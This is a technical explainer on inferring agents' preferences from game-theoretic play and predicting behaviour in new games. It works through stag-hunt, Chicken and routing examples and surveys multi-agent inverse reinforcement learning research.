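# Learning Preferences from Strategic Behaviour and Predicting Play in New Games

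## What is being learned, and what counts as a new game?

Learning preferences from strategic behaviour means using a record of what several interacting agents did to work out what they want. The agents may be drivers, bidders, firms or computer programs. Their behaviour is strategic because each one's best choice depends on what the others choose. An observer usually wants to learn these preferences to predict what the agents will do in a new game, meaning one that nobody has yet seen them play.

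Suppose an observer has spent months recording how 4,000 commuters cross a town. There are two routes, one through junction A and one through junction B. Each has a narrow stretch, which takes T/100 minutes when T cars use it, and a wide stretch, which always takes 45 minutes. The commuters split evenly, so everybody needs 20 + 45 = 65 minutes. Then the town opens a very short road from A to B that joins the two narrow stretches. At the old traffic levels, a driver using both narrow stretches would need only 40 minutes. But drivers keep switching until all 4,000 use the new road and the trip takes 80 minutes. The mathematician Dietrich Braess described this effect in 1968.

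The observer's records contain no trips over the new road, so the old route frequencies can't be used to forecast its traffic. An observer who has inferred that these drivers care about little besides travel time can calculate the new traffic from the map. This calculation assumes that the drivers' preferences stay the same after the road opens, that they adjust to one another until nobody wants to switch routes, and that the observer inferred their preferences correctly.

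### Games, utilities and equilibria

In a normal-form game all players choose at once, and a table gives each player's payoff for every combination of choices. The payoffs are utilities, numbers that say how much a player values each outcome. An observer can rarely see these. What the observer can often measure are properties of the outcome, such as the travel time, distance and fuel of a trip home. These are utility features, and Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell (2011), in *Computational Rationalization*, assume that a player's utility is a weighted sum of them:

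uᵢ(a) = w · xᵢ(a)

Here a is the outcome (everyone's actions taken together), xᵢ(a) is the known list of features that player i experiences in that outcome, and w is the unknown list of weights. A commuter who hates delay but hardly minds the cost of fuel has a large negative weight on time and a small negative weight on fuel.

The running example is a much smaller game in which two hunters each choose Stag or Hare. The table lists the first hunter's payoff, then the second's.

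| | Second plays Stag | Second plays Hare |
|---|---|---|
| First plays Stag | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| First plays Hare | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

(In the better-known version of the stag hunt a lone hare hunter still eats. Here a mismatch leaves both with nothing, which keeps the arithmetic short.)

A Nash equilibrium is a set of independent strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. This game has three. Two are both hunters playing Stag and both playing Hare, since a hunter who switches alone drops to 0, from 3 in the first case and 1 in the second. In the third, both hunters randomise. Against a partner who plays Stag with probability p, Stag earns 3p on average and Hare earns 1 − p, and these are equal at p = 1/4. So if each plays Stag a quarter of the time, neither can do better by changing. Each then earns 3/4 on average, less than in either of the other equilibria.

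Real players are seldom exactly at an equilibrium, and regret measures how far off they are. It is the most that a player could gain on average by a deviation, meaning a rule that changes the player's own action while the others keep theirs:

Regret(σ) = max E[ uᵢ(f(a)) − uᵢ(a) ]

The average E is over the outcomes a of the joint play σ, and the maximum is over all players i and all deviations f open to them. Suppose each hunter chooses by tossing their own coin. The four outcomes are equally likely, so each hunter averages (3 + 0 + 0 + 1)/4 = 1. Against such a partner, a hunter who always played Stag would average 3/2, and one who always played Hare would average 1/2. The regret is the gain from the best deviation, 3/2 − 1 = 1/2.

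Now suppose the hunters share a single coin, with heads meaning that both play Stag and tails that both play Hare. Each still plays Stag half the time, so a tally of each hunter's actions looks the same as before. But a hunter who sees tails knows that the partner will play Hare, so switching to Stag would reduce the hunter's payoff from 1 to 0. After heads, switching to Hare would reduce it from 3 to 0. Regret is therefore zero, although this is not a Nash equilibrium, because the two choices are not independent. It is a correlated equilibrium, a concept introduced by the game theorist Robert Aumann. In a correlated equilibrium, actions are drawn from a joint distribution, and no player gains by deviating from the recommended action. A traffic light can supply the recommendations. Tang, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning*, give the example of a navigation app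 that privately suggests a route to each driver. Players may not need a signal. Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell (2018), in *Computational Rationalization*, a longer paper under the 2011 title, point out that certain simple learning rules lead to correlated play when people play the same game together repeatedly.

Both concepts so far have players who never err. In a quantal response equilibrium players are noisy, and an action's probability rises with its expected payoff given how the others play, so that expensive mistakes are rarer than cheap ones. A common form for the hunters is

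P(Stag) = exp(λ·U(Stag)) / [exp(λ·U(Stag)) + exp(λ·U(Hare))]

where U is the expected payoff against the partner's own noisy play and λ says how strongly payoffs steer choice. At λ = 0 each hunter is tossing a coin. For very large λ the solutions lie close to the Nash equilibria. At λ = 1 the equation has a single solution, in which each hunter plays Stag about 94 percent of the time, so a moderate amount of noise has reduced three equilibria to one.

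Many interactions involve a series of choices. In a Markov game, the players' joint action earns each of them a reward and moves the game to its next state. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The definitions of regret and equilibrium still apply, with total reward over time replacing the single payoff.

### Inferring motives or copying actions

Behavioural cloning is one of two quite different ways to use a record of play. It copies the player's action frequencies without considering motives. *Learning Equilibria from Data* (Freihaut, Viano and colleagues, 2025) gives the rule for a game with finitely many states. The clone takes action a in state s with probability N(s, a)/N(s), the number of times the player took a in s divided by the number of visits to s. In a state that never appears in the data, the clone picks an action uniformly at random.

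Inverse reinforcement learning infers from behaviour a reward function under which that behaviour is sensible. With several agents, "sensible" means that the observed joint play is an equilibrium, or near one, under the inferred rewards. To predict play in a new game, the observer solves that game using those rewards. Fu, Tacchetti and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Strategic Structures in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, list three names for this inference: multi-agent inverse reinforcement learning, inverse game theory and the inverse equilibrium problem. The inferred rewards are seldom unique, since a single equilibrium can fit many reward structures, as Freihaut and Ramponi (2025) stress in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

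*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell (2000), addressed the single-agent problem. It characterised all the reward functions under which a given policy is optimal and gave three algorithms for picking one, the last of which needs only a finite set of observed trajectories. Economists had already been doing something similar with markets for decades, under the name structural econometrics. They write down a utility function with unknown parameters, assume a model of how the market reaches equilibrium, and look for the parameter values that agree with the data. In Waugh and colleagues' history of the field, Daniel McFadden (1974) estimated travellers' preferences among means of transport, and Berry, Levinsohn and Pakes (1995) estimated preferences on both sides of the car market, where manufacturers set prices strategically. Junichi Suzuki (2010) studied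 how regulation affects mid-scale hotel chains. Waugh and colleagues object that this work generally offers no guarantee on how many observations or how much computing an estimate needs. Their 2011 paper brought the machine-learning approach to games with several players. Its stated aim was to extract the players' motives in order to imitate them in "similarly structured, but unobserved games", and it used regret in place of the single-agent criterion of optimality.

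### Three kinds of new game

A game can be new in its payoffs or rules, in its opponents, or in its numbers of players and actions. Learned preferences carry over under different conditions in each case. Waugh and colleagues covered two of these cases in a routing experiment. They simulated seven drivers with four routes home, learned from the drivers' choices, and predicted traffic in four altered versions of the game.

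In one version, roadworks delay traffic on the main road. The players and their options stay the same, and only the consequences change. For a prediction to make sense here, the weights w must stay the same and the features must keep their meaning. The observer then works out the new travel times and applies the old weights to them. Waugh and colleagues explicitly assume that one unknown utility function is fixed across the whole family of games. Whether this assumption holds depends partly on what the observer chose to measure. Another of their versions is a petrol shortage, which they model by making fuel economy matter more to the drivers. If the recorded feature is litres burnt, the weight on it has changed and the old estimate is now wrong. If the observer had instead recorded money spent on fuel, a higher price would change the feature and could leave the weight unchanged.

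Fixed weights are also not enough. If the payoff for two Hares rises from 1 to 2, (Stag, Stag) and (Hare, Hare) are still equilibria, and the randomised equilibrium moves from 1/4 to 2/5 (the solution of 3p = 2(1 − p)). An observer who knows the utilities perfectly still does not know which of the three the hunters will play. Some part of how players get from utilities to actions must also stay the same, such as a habit of settling on the equilibrium that pays most, or a stable noise level λ. This requirement applies to every kind of new game and is easy to overlook because the word "preferences" does not cover it.

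A game can also be new because the agent faces a different partner under the same rules. Suppose a hunter and its partners have always played Stag, but the next partner always plays Hare. A clone of the hunter keeps playing Stag and earns 0. The hunter's actual utilities favour switching to Hare, which earns 1, provided the hunter knows or learns how the new partner plays. For this kind of transfer, the agent's utility must depend on outcomes and not on who the partner is. The inferred utility must also be correct for outcomes that the old partners never brought about, which is difficult if the data contain none of them. Fu and colleagues formalise this requirement by calling a learned reward player-agnostic if, whatever the others play, the best return the agent can get under the learned reward is within a small ε of the best it can get under the true one.

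The town's new road is an example of the remaining kind of new game, in which the number of actions or players changes. Waugh and colleagues have one version with an added highway and another with an eighth driver. The old features must be able to describe the new outcomes. If the highway charges a toll and no earlier road did, months of route choices contain no information about how much drivers mind tolls. An added player also needs weights. Waugh and colleagues assume that all drivers share one utility function, so the eighth driver gets the weights of the other seven. If they had given each driver separate weights, the data would have contained no information about the newcomer's. The payoff rule must also cover the added player. For example, the table for two hunters does not include what three hunters get when two play Stag and one plays Hare.

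Outside simulations these changes tend to arrive together. A new road attracts new drivers and alters the travel times on all the old ones.

### Three yardsticks

Researchers use a different measure of success for each goal. A traffic planner wants a forecast that matches what drivers do, the designer of a navigation app wants recommendations that no driver has a reason to ignore, and the developer of a bidding program wants it to make money in the next auction.

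Log loss suits the planner. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each observed outcome, −(1/T) Σ log₂ q(aₜ) over T outcomes, and lower is better. A uniform guess over the hunters' four outcomes has a log loss of log₂ 4 = 2 bits per round. Calculating log loss requires only the observed actions and the model's probabilities, so it works for human data, where nobody knows the true utilities.

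The Nash gap is the largest gain that any player could get by deviating from the learned joint policy. It is zero at a Nash equilibrium and positive everywhere else. For games in which one player's gain is the other's loss, Freihaut and colleagues use a variant that adds up the two players' possible gains and is zero in the same cases. *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation* (2026) credits Waugh and colleagues with first making the gap the goal of imitation in one-shot games, and Tang and colleagues with doing so explicitly for Markov games with any number of players. Computing the gap requires knowing the true rewards, so in practice it is mostly used in simulations.

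The last measure is the payoff an agent earns in the new game when it acts on what the observer learned. This measure also requires knowing the true rewards or using money as a proxy for them.

The three can rank the same models differently. Suppose the observed hunters each toss their own coin, and we compare three models of them. The last column gives the average payoff of a player who follows the model in a new game against a partner who always plays Hare.

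| Model of each hunter | Log loss (bits) | Nash gap | Payoff against a Hare player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag with probability 1/2 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Stag with probability 1/4 | 2.4 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Always Stag | infinite | 0 | 0 |

The model that describes the hunters exactly has the best log loss but the worst Nash gap, because the hunters are not in equilibrium. "Always Stag" is an exact equilibrium but predicts their play very badly, since it gives probability zero to three outcomes that keep happening. Tang and colleagues proved that, in Markov games, a learner can match the observed play exactly and still leave some player a large gain from deviating.

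Fu and colleagues found a disagreement of this kind in Keep-Away, a simulated game in which one player tries to reach a landmark and an adversary tries to push it away. They inferred a reward for each player separately, holding the other player to its observed behaviour, and trained new policies on the results. The largest regret of these policies was only 0.067, against 0.011 for the original players and 41.3 for random ones, but the first player's return was −6.50, worse than the original player's −3.84 and a plain clone's −3.87. Policies can be near an equilibrium and still give very different returns, as when both players choose Stag or both choose Hare. The regret figure may also be too low, because Fu and colleagues estimated it by using an optimiser to search for better policies, and they note that the result depends on how well the optimiser performs.

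Fu and colleagues' main evidence on payoff in a new game is a simulated first-price auction, in which the highest of four bidders wins and pays their bid. They learned from one set of bidders and then lowered the average valuations of the first bidder's three rivals. In the new auction, the first bidder's equilibrium strategy earned 0.464 on average. Keeping the old bidding rule earned 0.386, and recalculating bids from the valuation inferred in the old auction earned 0.458. The old rule's results varied considerably between runs (standard deviation 0.117), so its average shortfall is less certain than it appears from the averages alone. In the same test, they also inferred the bidder's utility with a neural network, which assumes almost nothing about the utility's form. That version earned 0.366, slightly less than keeping the old rule.

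## Why is learning from several agents different from learning from one?

Even when an agent acts alone, a reward function can fit all of its recorded behaviour and still give wrong predictions in a new setting. For a single agent, researchers have worked out fairly exactly which parts of the reward the behaviour reveals and which further observations would reveal the rest. Their results rest on assumptions that fail once there are other players with their own goals.

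### What one agent's behaviour reveals

An agent that never errs reveals little. Each choice shows only that the chosen action was at least as good as the others. A reward of zero for everything is consistent with that, since it makes all actions equally good. Errors are more informative, provided the observer knows how they arise. If expensive errors are rarer than cheap ones by a known formula, the frequency of an error shows how much it cost. The usual formula is the one-player version of the quantal response rule:

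π(a|s) = exp(λ[Q(s, a) − V(s)])

Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and then acting as usual, V(s) is the value of being in s, and λ again measures how strongly payoffs influence choice. Q(s, a) equals the immediate reward r(s, a) plus γ times the value of the next state s′, where γ is a discount factor below 1 that gives less weight to later rewards.

What could an observer who knew the probabilities π exactly say about r? Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, answer this by rearranging the formula:

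r(s, a) = (1/λ) log π(a|s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)]

The observer can calculate the first term, given λ, but the policy contains no information about V. Cao and colleagues proved that for any choice of V, one number for each state, exactly one reward produces the observed policy. With n states and k actions, the reward consists of nk numbers. The policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state add up to one, so n numbers remain free, one for each state, as in V.

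The rewards that fit the same policy differ by what Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell (1999) called potential-based shaping. Shaping assigns each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step from s to s′. The agent receives γΦ(s′) for entering s′ and loses Φ(s′) one step later on leaving it. These amounts cancel after discounting, so over a whole journey only the potential of the starting state is left, which the agent's actions can't change.

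Suppose a walker with discount factor γ = 0.9 stands at a fork. The right path has a view worth 5. The left path is worth 0 in itself but leads to a café worth 10 one step later, so going left is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. A second walker doesn't care about cafés but gets 9 from the left path itself. Both compare 9 with 5, so they go left equally often, and we can't tell them apart from any record of their walks. (A potential of 10 at the café and 0 elsewhere turns the first walker's reward into the second's.) Now suppose the council diverts the left path away from the café. The first walker compares 0 with 5 and mostly goes right, while the second goes left as often as before.

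An observer who sees the walkers both before and after the diversion can separate the two motives. Cao and colleagues proved a general version of this result. If an agent with one reward function acts in two environments that differ enough in how actions lead to states, its behaviour determines the reward up to an added constant, which doesn't affect its choices. A difference in patience can also separate the motives. With γ = 0.5, the café-lover values going left at 5, the same as going right, while the second walker still values going left at 9.

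It is hard to tell from the original definition whether two environments "differ enough". Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) replaced it with a calculation in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The observer combines the transition probabilities of both environments into one matrix and computes its rank, the number of linearly independent rows. The reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if the rank is 2n − 1. Restricting the reward to a weighted sum of a few known features, as Waugh and colleagues do, makes identification easier.

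Rolland and colleagues also proved that no number of environments is enough to learn an agent's preferences fully if the environments contain a variable that evolves on its own, such as the weather or a stock index. A sailor's choices can't show how much they enjoy sunshine if nothing they do brings it. This gap is harmless as long as the weather is also outside the sailor's control in the new environment.

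### Carrying one agent's reward to a new environment

These theorems assume that the observer knows the policies exactly, which can matter a lot when the record is finite. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives an example with two states, worth 1 and 0 per step. In the first environment the agent's actions have no influence on the next state, and in the second they have a very small one. The rank condition holds however small that influence is, so in theory the reward is identifiable. But an agent with so little influence acts almost at random whatever its reward, so a reward with the sign reversed fits both records nearly perfectly. In a third environment, where the agent can choose to stay in the good state, planning with the reversed reward loses about 4.81, where earning 1 at every step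 would total 10.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore measure how different two environments are by the angles between the sets of reward changes that each leaves undetected. If the angles are large enough, a reward that nearly fits the records from both environments transfers to any new transition probabilities. A record from a single environment supports transfer only to small changes in those probabilities. More data from the same environment still improves the estimate of the part of the reward that is identifiable there. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) shows that the squared error in the reward's parameters falls in inverse proportion to the number of recorded trajectories.

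An observer who can choose the environments should therefore choose them carefully. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, select the next environment by how much it would reveal about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. They prove that the loss in a new environment has one component that shrinks as demonstrations accumulate and another that no number of demonstrations reduces, because it comes from aspects of the reward that none of the available environments reveals.

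Their simulations show how large the second component can be. Each method received 100 demonstrations, either from ten varied environments or from just one of them, and was then tested on 1,000 unseen environments.

| What the learner did | Worst loss in unseen environments (×100) |
|---|---|
| Inferred a reward, choosing each environment | 12.6 |
| Inferred a reward, taking the environments in turn | 19.6 |
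| Copied actions in one environment | 20.0 |
| Inferred a reward in one environment | 24.4 |

The reward inferred in a single environment did worse than plain copying, and did so again when the ten environments differed from one another more evenly (18.2 against 15.1). So inferring motives doesn't guarantee better transfer, even with one agent and a correct model of its errors. In another test, on random mazes, the selection rule often picked mazes with no reachable goal. The agent wandered evenly through these, which showed that it valued all the reachable squares equally.

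An observer who estimates the reward first and then plans as though the estimate were exact carries any error into the plan. Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, solve the estimation and planning problems together, which removes the leading effect of one kind of error. In a simulator of sepsis treatment with few demonstrations, this reduced the mean squared error of the estimated action values from 5.41 to 3.17, but the regret of the resulting treatment policy fell only from 0.171 to 0.168.

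An observer who can't study more environments still has to act on one of the many rewards that fit the observed behaviour. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) choose the option that does best under the least favourable of these rewards. In *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025), they instead plan with an average of the rewards, arguing that planning for the worst case can be too cautious.

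A problem can involve many agents without being strategic. Tran, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, infer a separate reward for each of many agents who act in the same environment. In their example, a train line closes and commuters who weigh speed, cost and crowding differently find new routes. They assume that the agents' choice patterns are mixtures of a few shared ones, so one commuter's record need not cover every station if other commuters' records do. The method plans each commuter's route separately, in a new environment that the analyst describes beforehand. But the crowding on the remaining lines depends on where the other commuters go, which is part of what the analyst is trying to predict. This dependence hardly matters if the trains have plenty of room, but in Braess's town it accounts for the whole increase from 65 minutes to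 80.

### Holding the other players fixed

One way to get back to the single-agent problem is to take the other players' behaviour as given. If they all follow fixed policies, then from one player's point of view they are part of the environment, like the weather. That player faces an ordinary decision problem, which Fu and colleagues call the induced Markov decision process. Its transition probabilities and rewards are averages over what the others do:

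T̄(s′|s, aᵢ) = Σ π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ|s) T(s′|s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)

R̄ᵢ(s, aᵢ) = Σ π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ|s) Rᵢ(s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)

Here a₋ᵢ denotes the actions of every player except i, π₋ᵢ denotes their policies, and each sum is over all combinations of the other players' actions. A set of policies is a Nash equilibrium exactly when each player's policy is optimal in that player's own induced process.

Fu and colleagues use this fact to split a problem with N players into N problems with one. For each player in turn, they keep the others' behaviour fixed as observed and apply a single-agent method. In a Markov game, the observer must first estimate the other players' policies, for instance by behavioural cloning, to simulate them. This reduction doesn't require solving the game, whereas most earlier methods for several players alternate between guessing the rewards and solving the whole game for an equilibrium, which is slow and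 gives ambiguous results when the game has several equilibria.

Its guarantees depend on a condition called utility matching. A policy trained on the inferred reward must earn within ε of what the observed policy earns, under every reward function the observer considers possible. This excludes trivial answers such as a reward of zero everywhere. Given this condition, Fu and colleagues prove that in both normal-form and Markov games, the observed play is an approximate equilibrium under the inferred rewards, in which no player can gain more than ε by deviating.

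The result concerns the observed players, but an observer usually wants to train new policies on the inferred rewards and let those play one another. In a second theorem, Fu and colleagues prove that in normal-form games the regret of the new policies exceeds that of the observed play by at most 2Nε, whichever of the possible rewards is the true one. The proof replaces the observed players with the trained ones one at a time. Each replacement changes a player's payoff by at most ε, so replacing all N players changes it by at most Nε. By the same argument, the payoff from the best deviation also changes by at most Nε. The argument fails in Markov games because replacing one player also changes which states the others reach. Fu and colleagues leave open whether a similar guarantee is possible there.

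Errors in the estimated policies weaken the guarantees further. Suppose that in every state each estimated policy is within c of the true one, where c is the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of actions. The ε in the utility-matching condition then grows to

ε + 2·r_max·N·c / (1 − γ)²

where r_max is the largest possible reward per step. With two players, rewards of at most 1 and an error of one percentage point (c = 0.01), the added term is 4 when γ = 0.9, out of a possible total reward of 10. When γ = 0.99 it is 400 out of a possible 100, so the bound guarantees nothing. And c is the worst error over all states, including those missing from the record, where a clone picks its actions at random.

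### One row of the payoff table

Even with perfect estimates and unlimited data, the reduction discards information. In a normal-form game, it gives one number for each of the player's own actions, which is that action's average payoff against what the others did. If the others always did the same thing, these numbers are a single row of the player's payoff table. Otherwise, they are a weighted average of rows. In the seven-driver routing game, where each driver has four routes, one driver's full table has 4⁷ = 16,384 entries, but the reduction gives only four numbers.

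In the earlier example, the hunter's partner chooses by tossing a coin, so the hunter averages 3/2 from Stag and 1/2 from Hare. A second hunter might get 3/2 from Stag and 1/2 from Hare whatever the partner does. With the coin-tossing partner, both hunters have the same averages and behave identically. If the next partner always plays Hare, the first hunter should switch to Hare, but the second should keep playing Stag.

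Cao and colleagues' remedy for a lone agent requires the same reward function in two environments, so it cannot be applied directly to several agents. A new partner may change the transition probabilities, but also changes the averaged reward, in this example from 3/2 and 1/2 to 0 and 1. The observer would have to infer utilities over combinations of everyone's actions. This is easier if the observer already knows how the others' actions affect the outcome. For example, an observer who infers a driver's dislike of delay from average travel times can apply it to any level of traffic for which they can work out the delay.

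Fu and colleagues use the game of Chicken to demonstrate the problem. Two drivers approach a crossing, and each either swerves or goes straight. The table lists the first driver's payoff, then the second's.

| True payoffs | Second swerves | Second goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| First swerves | 0, 0 | −1, +1 |
| First goes straight | +1, −1 | −10, −10 |

They recorded the equilibrium in which the first driver swerves and the second goes straight, and ran the reduction on it. It returned these rewards:

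| Inferred payoffs | Second swerves | Second goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| First swerves | 0.255, −0.233 | 0.255, 0.267 |
| First goes straight | −0.245, −0.233 | −0.245, 0.267 |

Policies trained on the inferred rewards reproduce the recorded behaviour exactly, with zero regret, so the inference is a complete success by the usual tests. But Fu and colleagues point out that the inferred game is cooperative. The first driver likes swerving, the second likes going straight, and both get their best outcome together. The inferred rewards leave out the danger of a crash. In the true game, the first driver avoids a loss of 9 by swerving and the second gains 1 by going straight. Both inferred differences are 0.5, because a record without errors shows only which action each driver preferred.

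The mistake matters when a driver meets someone new. Suppose the second driver's next opponent always goes straight. Under the true payoffs, the driver's best choice is to swerve and lose 1, but the inferred payoffs make going straight look better, which leads to a crash and a loss of 10. Fu and colleagues suggest that data from a second or third equilibrium could help identify which game the drivers are playing.

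The reduction also produced the Keep-Away policies described earlier, whose largest regret was 0.067. The stronger theorem does not cover that game, because the adversary's pushing changes where the other player can go next. The largest regret was 0.032 for cloning and 0.033 for MA-GAIL, a method that trains a classifier to tell learned play from recorded play and uses its output as the reward. Fu and colleagues treat the three methods as roughly equivalent, since these figures varied widely over ten runs (the standard deviation for the reduction was 0.063). It is encouraging that the reduction works at all outside the conditions of its theorem. But cloning did just as well without inferring any reward, so the experiment can't show whether the inferred rewards would help against a different adversary.

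### Equilibria, beliefs and motives

Holding the others fixed also hides the fact that a game, unlike a single-agent problem, may have no single optimal value. A lone agent may have several optimal policies, but they all earn the same, so an observer who knows the reward knows what optimal behaviour is worth. The two hunters, by contrast, can be in equilibrium earning 3 each, 1 each or 3/4 each. The single-agent theorems assume noise of a known size because it leaves a lone agent with exactly one optimal policy, but a game with such noise may still have several equilibria. At λ = 1 the hunters' quantal response equation has one solution, but at λ = 5 it has three, in which each hunter plays Stag about 0.8 percent of the time, about 17 percent of the time or almost always. In purely competitive games, however, where one player's gain is the other's loss, every equilibrium gives a player the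 same payoff. For competitive Markov games with noisy players, *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (2026) gives rank conditions, much like those for a lone agent, under which the reward is identifiable.

Players also act on what they expect of one another. When two players choose at the same time, neither can respond to the other's actual move. *MA-UITD* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines the value of an action as its average over the player's own belief about what the others will do. An observer can easily mistake a wrong belief for a preference.

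Suppose a hunter and a partner each play Stag half the time. Under the quantal response rule, the hunter must expect the same payoff from both actions. An observer who assumes that the hunter knows how often the partner plays Stag will conclude that a shared stag and a shared hare are worth the same. But if the hunter wrongly believes that the partner plays Stag only a quarter of the time, the stag must be worth three times as much as the hare, since 1/4 × 3 = 3/4 × 1. From the same choices, the observer will therefore estimate the ratio of the stag's value to the hare's as either 1 or 3, depending on the assumed belief.

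Theories of strategic behaviour differ in the beliefs they assign to players. In an equilibrium, each player's belief matches what the others actually do. In level-k reasoning, each player expects the others to reason one step less than they do. Zhang and colleagues show that both fit into their formula without any change to the reward. To estimate the reward, they assume that beliefs match the recorded behaviour and look for a reward compatible with the data, without claiming that it is the only one. They applied the method to recordings of animals foraging together and inferred different rewards for leaders and followers. If followers systematically misjudged the leaders, the results would wrongly show this error as a difference in what they want. Beliefs about goals raise a similar difficulty, because methods commonly assume that agents know each other's goals from the start. Wu and colleagues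 (2023) drop this assumption, according to the review in *DIML* (2026).

Finally, an act can have more possible reasons when other agents are involved. A driver who swerves may be afraid of a crash, want to help the other driver, or be returning a favour from the day before. The wheel may also have slipped. These explanations predict different behaviour when the driver meets a stranger who is certain to swerve. The frightened driver now has nothing to fear and goes straight. The helpful driver swerves again, and the driver who was returning a favour no longer has that reason to swerve.

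An observer can only infer motives that the model can represent. If the recorded state leaves out yesterday's moves, a driver who swerves exactly when the other swerved the day before will seem to swerve at random. If utility depends only on a driver's own outcome, the observer will have to attribute helpfulness to fear or error. Threats are harder still to infer, because a threat that works never has to be carried out. When the first driver always swerves, the record contains no crashes, so the payoff of −10 that explains the swerving never appears.

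## What does observed equilibrium play leave undetermined?

An observer of equilibrium play learns how each player's action compares with that player's alternatives, given what everyone else was doing. The observer does not see the payoffs in situations that the players avoided, such as the crash in Chicken. A short calculation for the two hunters shows how much this leaves undetermined and what each further assumption adds.

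### The feasible reward set

Freihaut and Ramponi collect all the possible explanations of a record into a feasible reward set. It contains every reward function under which the observed joint policy π is a Nash equilibrium, which means that

Vᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) ≥ Vᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ)

for every player i, every starting state and every alternative policy πᵢ′. Vᵢ is the total reward that player i can expect. If the players really are in equilibrium, the set includes their true rewards. It also includes a reward of zero everywhere.

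Suppose the observer always sees both hunters play Stag and doesn't know their payoffs. Each hunter's choice depends on two numbers. Let x be what a hunter gains by playing Stag instead of Hare when their partner plays Stag, and let y be what they gain by playing Hare instead of Stag when their partner plays Hare. In the true game, x = 3 and y = 1, but the observer can infer only that x is at least 0 for each hunter. The four payoffs that the hunters get when their partner plays Hare could be anything.

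Freihaut and Ramponi give two examples of games that fit this record.

| Game A | Second plays Stag | Second plays Hare |
|---|---|---|
| First plays Stag | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| First plays Hare | 0, 0 | −1, −1 |

| Game B | Second plays Stag | Second plays Hare |
|---|---|---|
| First plays Stag | 2, 2 | −1, 2 |
| First plays Hare | 2, −1 | −10, −10 |

In game A, Stag is the better choice whatever the partner does, so both playing Hare is no longer an equilibrium. It is no longer an equilibrium in game B either, and both outcomes in which one hunter plays Stag and the other plays Hare have become equilibria. If an observer trained new hunters on game B, the first might settle on Stag and the second on Hare. In the true game, both would then earn 0, and the second hunter could gain 3 by switching to Stag.

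The loss can be much larger in a Markov game. Freihaut and Ramponi construct one in which both players earn 1 at every later step if their first moves match, and nothing otherwise. An observer who sees only one equilibrium can infer rewards like those of game B, which has three pure equilibria, including two in which the first moves differ. If players trained on the inferred rewards are equally likely to reach any of the three, their expected Nash gap under the true rewards is at least 2/(3(1 − γ)), or about 6.7 when γ = 0.9 and 67 when γ = 0.99.

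They state this result for any algorithm that returns a feasible, non-constant reward, but their proof gives only one bad reward, which depends on a tie. In game B, the second hunter gets 2 from either action when the first plays Stag. Without the tie, the mismatch would not be an equilibrium. An observer who assumes that players strictly prefer the actions they took can therefore rule out game B, but not game A.

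Freihaut and Ramponi tried a rule of this kind on a 3 × 3 grid where two players each head for their own goal. The rule selects the feasible reward that makes the observed actions better than the alternatives by the widest margin. When they changed the grid so that moving up from certain squares succeeded only half the time, clones of the original players still did reasonably well. When an obstacle blocked the old path, the first player's clone never reached its goal, and the inferred reward led to a much smaller Nash gap than cloning did. So a reward can be useful without being uniquely determined. But the grid is a favourable case, because each player mostly needs to find a way to its own goal.

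Seeing more equilibria would shrink the feasible set. If the observer also saw the hunters settle on Hare, they would learn that y is at least 0. The randomised equilibrium is more informative, because a hunter who is willing to randomise must expect the same payoff from both actions. If their partner plays Stag a quarter of the time, then x/4 = 3y/4, so x = 3y. On its own, this equation also allows x = −3 and y = −1, the payoffs of hunters who want to choose different actions. Together, the three equilibria determine everything except the scale of the payoffs. Freihaut and Ramponi define a second feasible set for an observer who has all of a game's equilibria, but players who have settled on one equilibrium have no reason to demonstrate the others.

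### One equation for two unknowns

Noisy players do sometimes try the other action, and the frequency of these trials contains information about payoffs. At λ = 1, both hunters play Stag about 94.06 percent of the time. The quantal response rule says that the logarithm of the odds of Stag equals λ times its expected advantage over Hare. For each hunter this gives

0.9406x − 0.0594y = log(0.9406/0.0594) = 2.762

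The true values x = 3 and y = 1 satisfy this equation, but so do x = 2.5 and y = −6.9, up to rounding. A hunter with the second pair of values would prefer Stag even when the partner plays Hare. Both pairs reproduce the observed behaviour, so no amount of further data from the same equilibrium can distinguish them.

The two hunters would play very differently with a partner who plays Stag only 10 percent of the time. The true hunter's expected advantage from Stag would be 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.6, so the hunter would play Stag about 35 percent of the time. The other hunter's advantage would be 0.25 + 6.21 = 6.46, so that hunter would play Stag over 99 percent of the time. Observing play with a second partner who plays Stag at a different rate would therefore supply the missing equation.

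The equation is much more informative about x than about y, because the partner seldom plays Hare. Even if the observer knows from other evidence that x lies between 2.9 and 3.1, y could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 2.6, so the observer still can't tell whether the hunter wants to match a partner who plays Hare.

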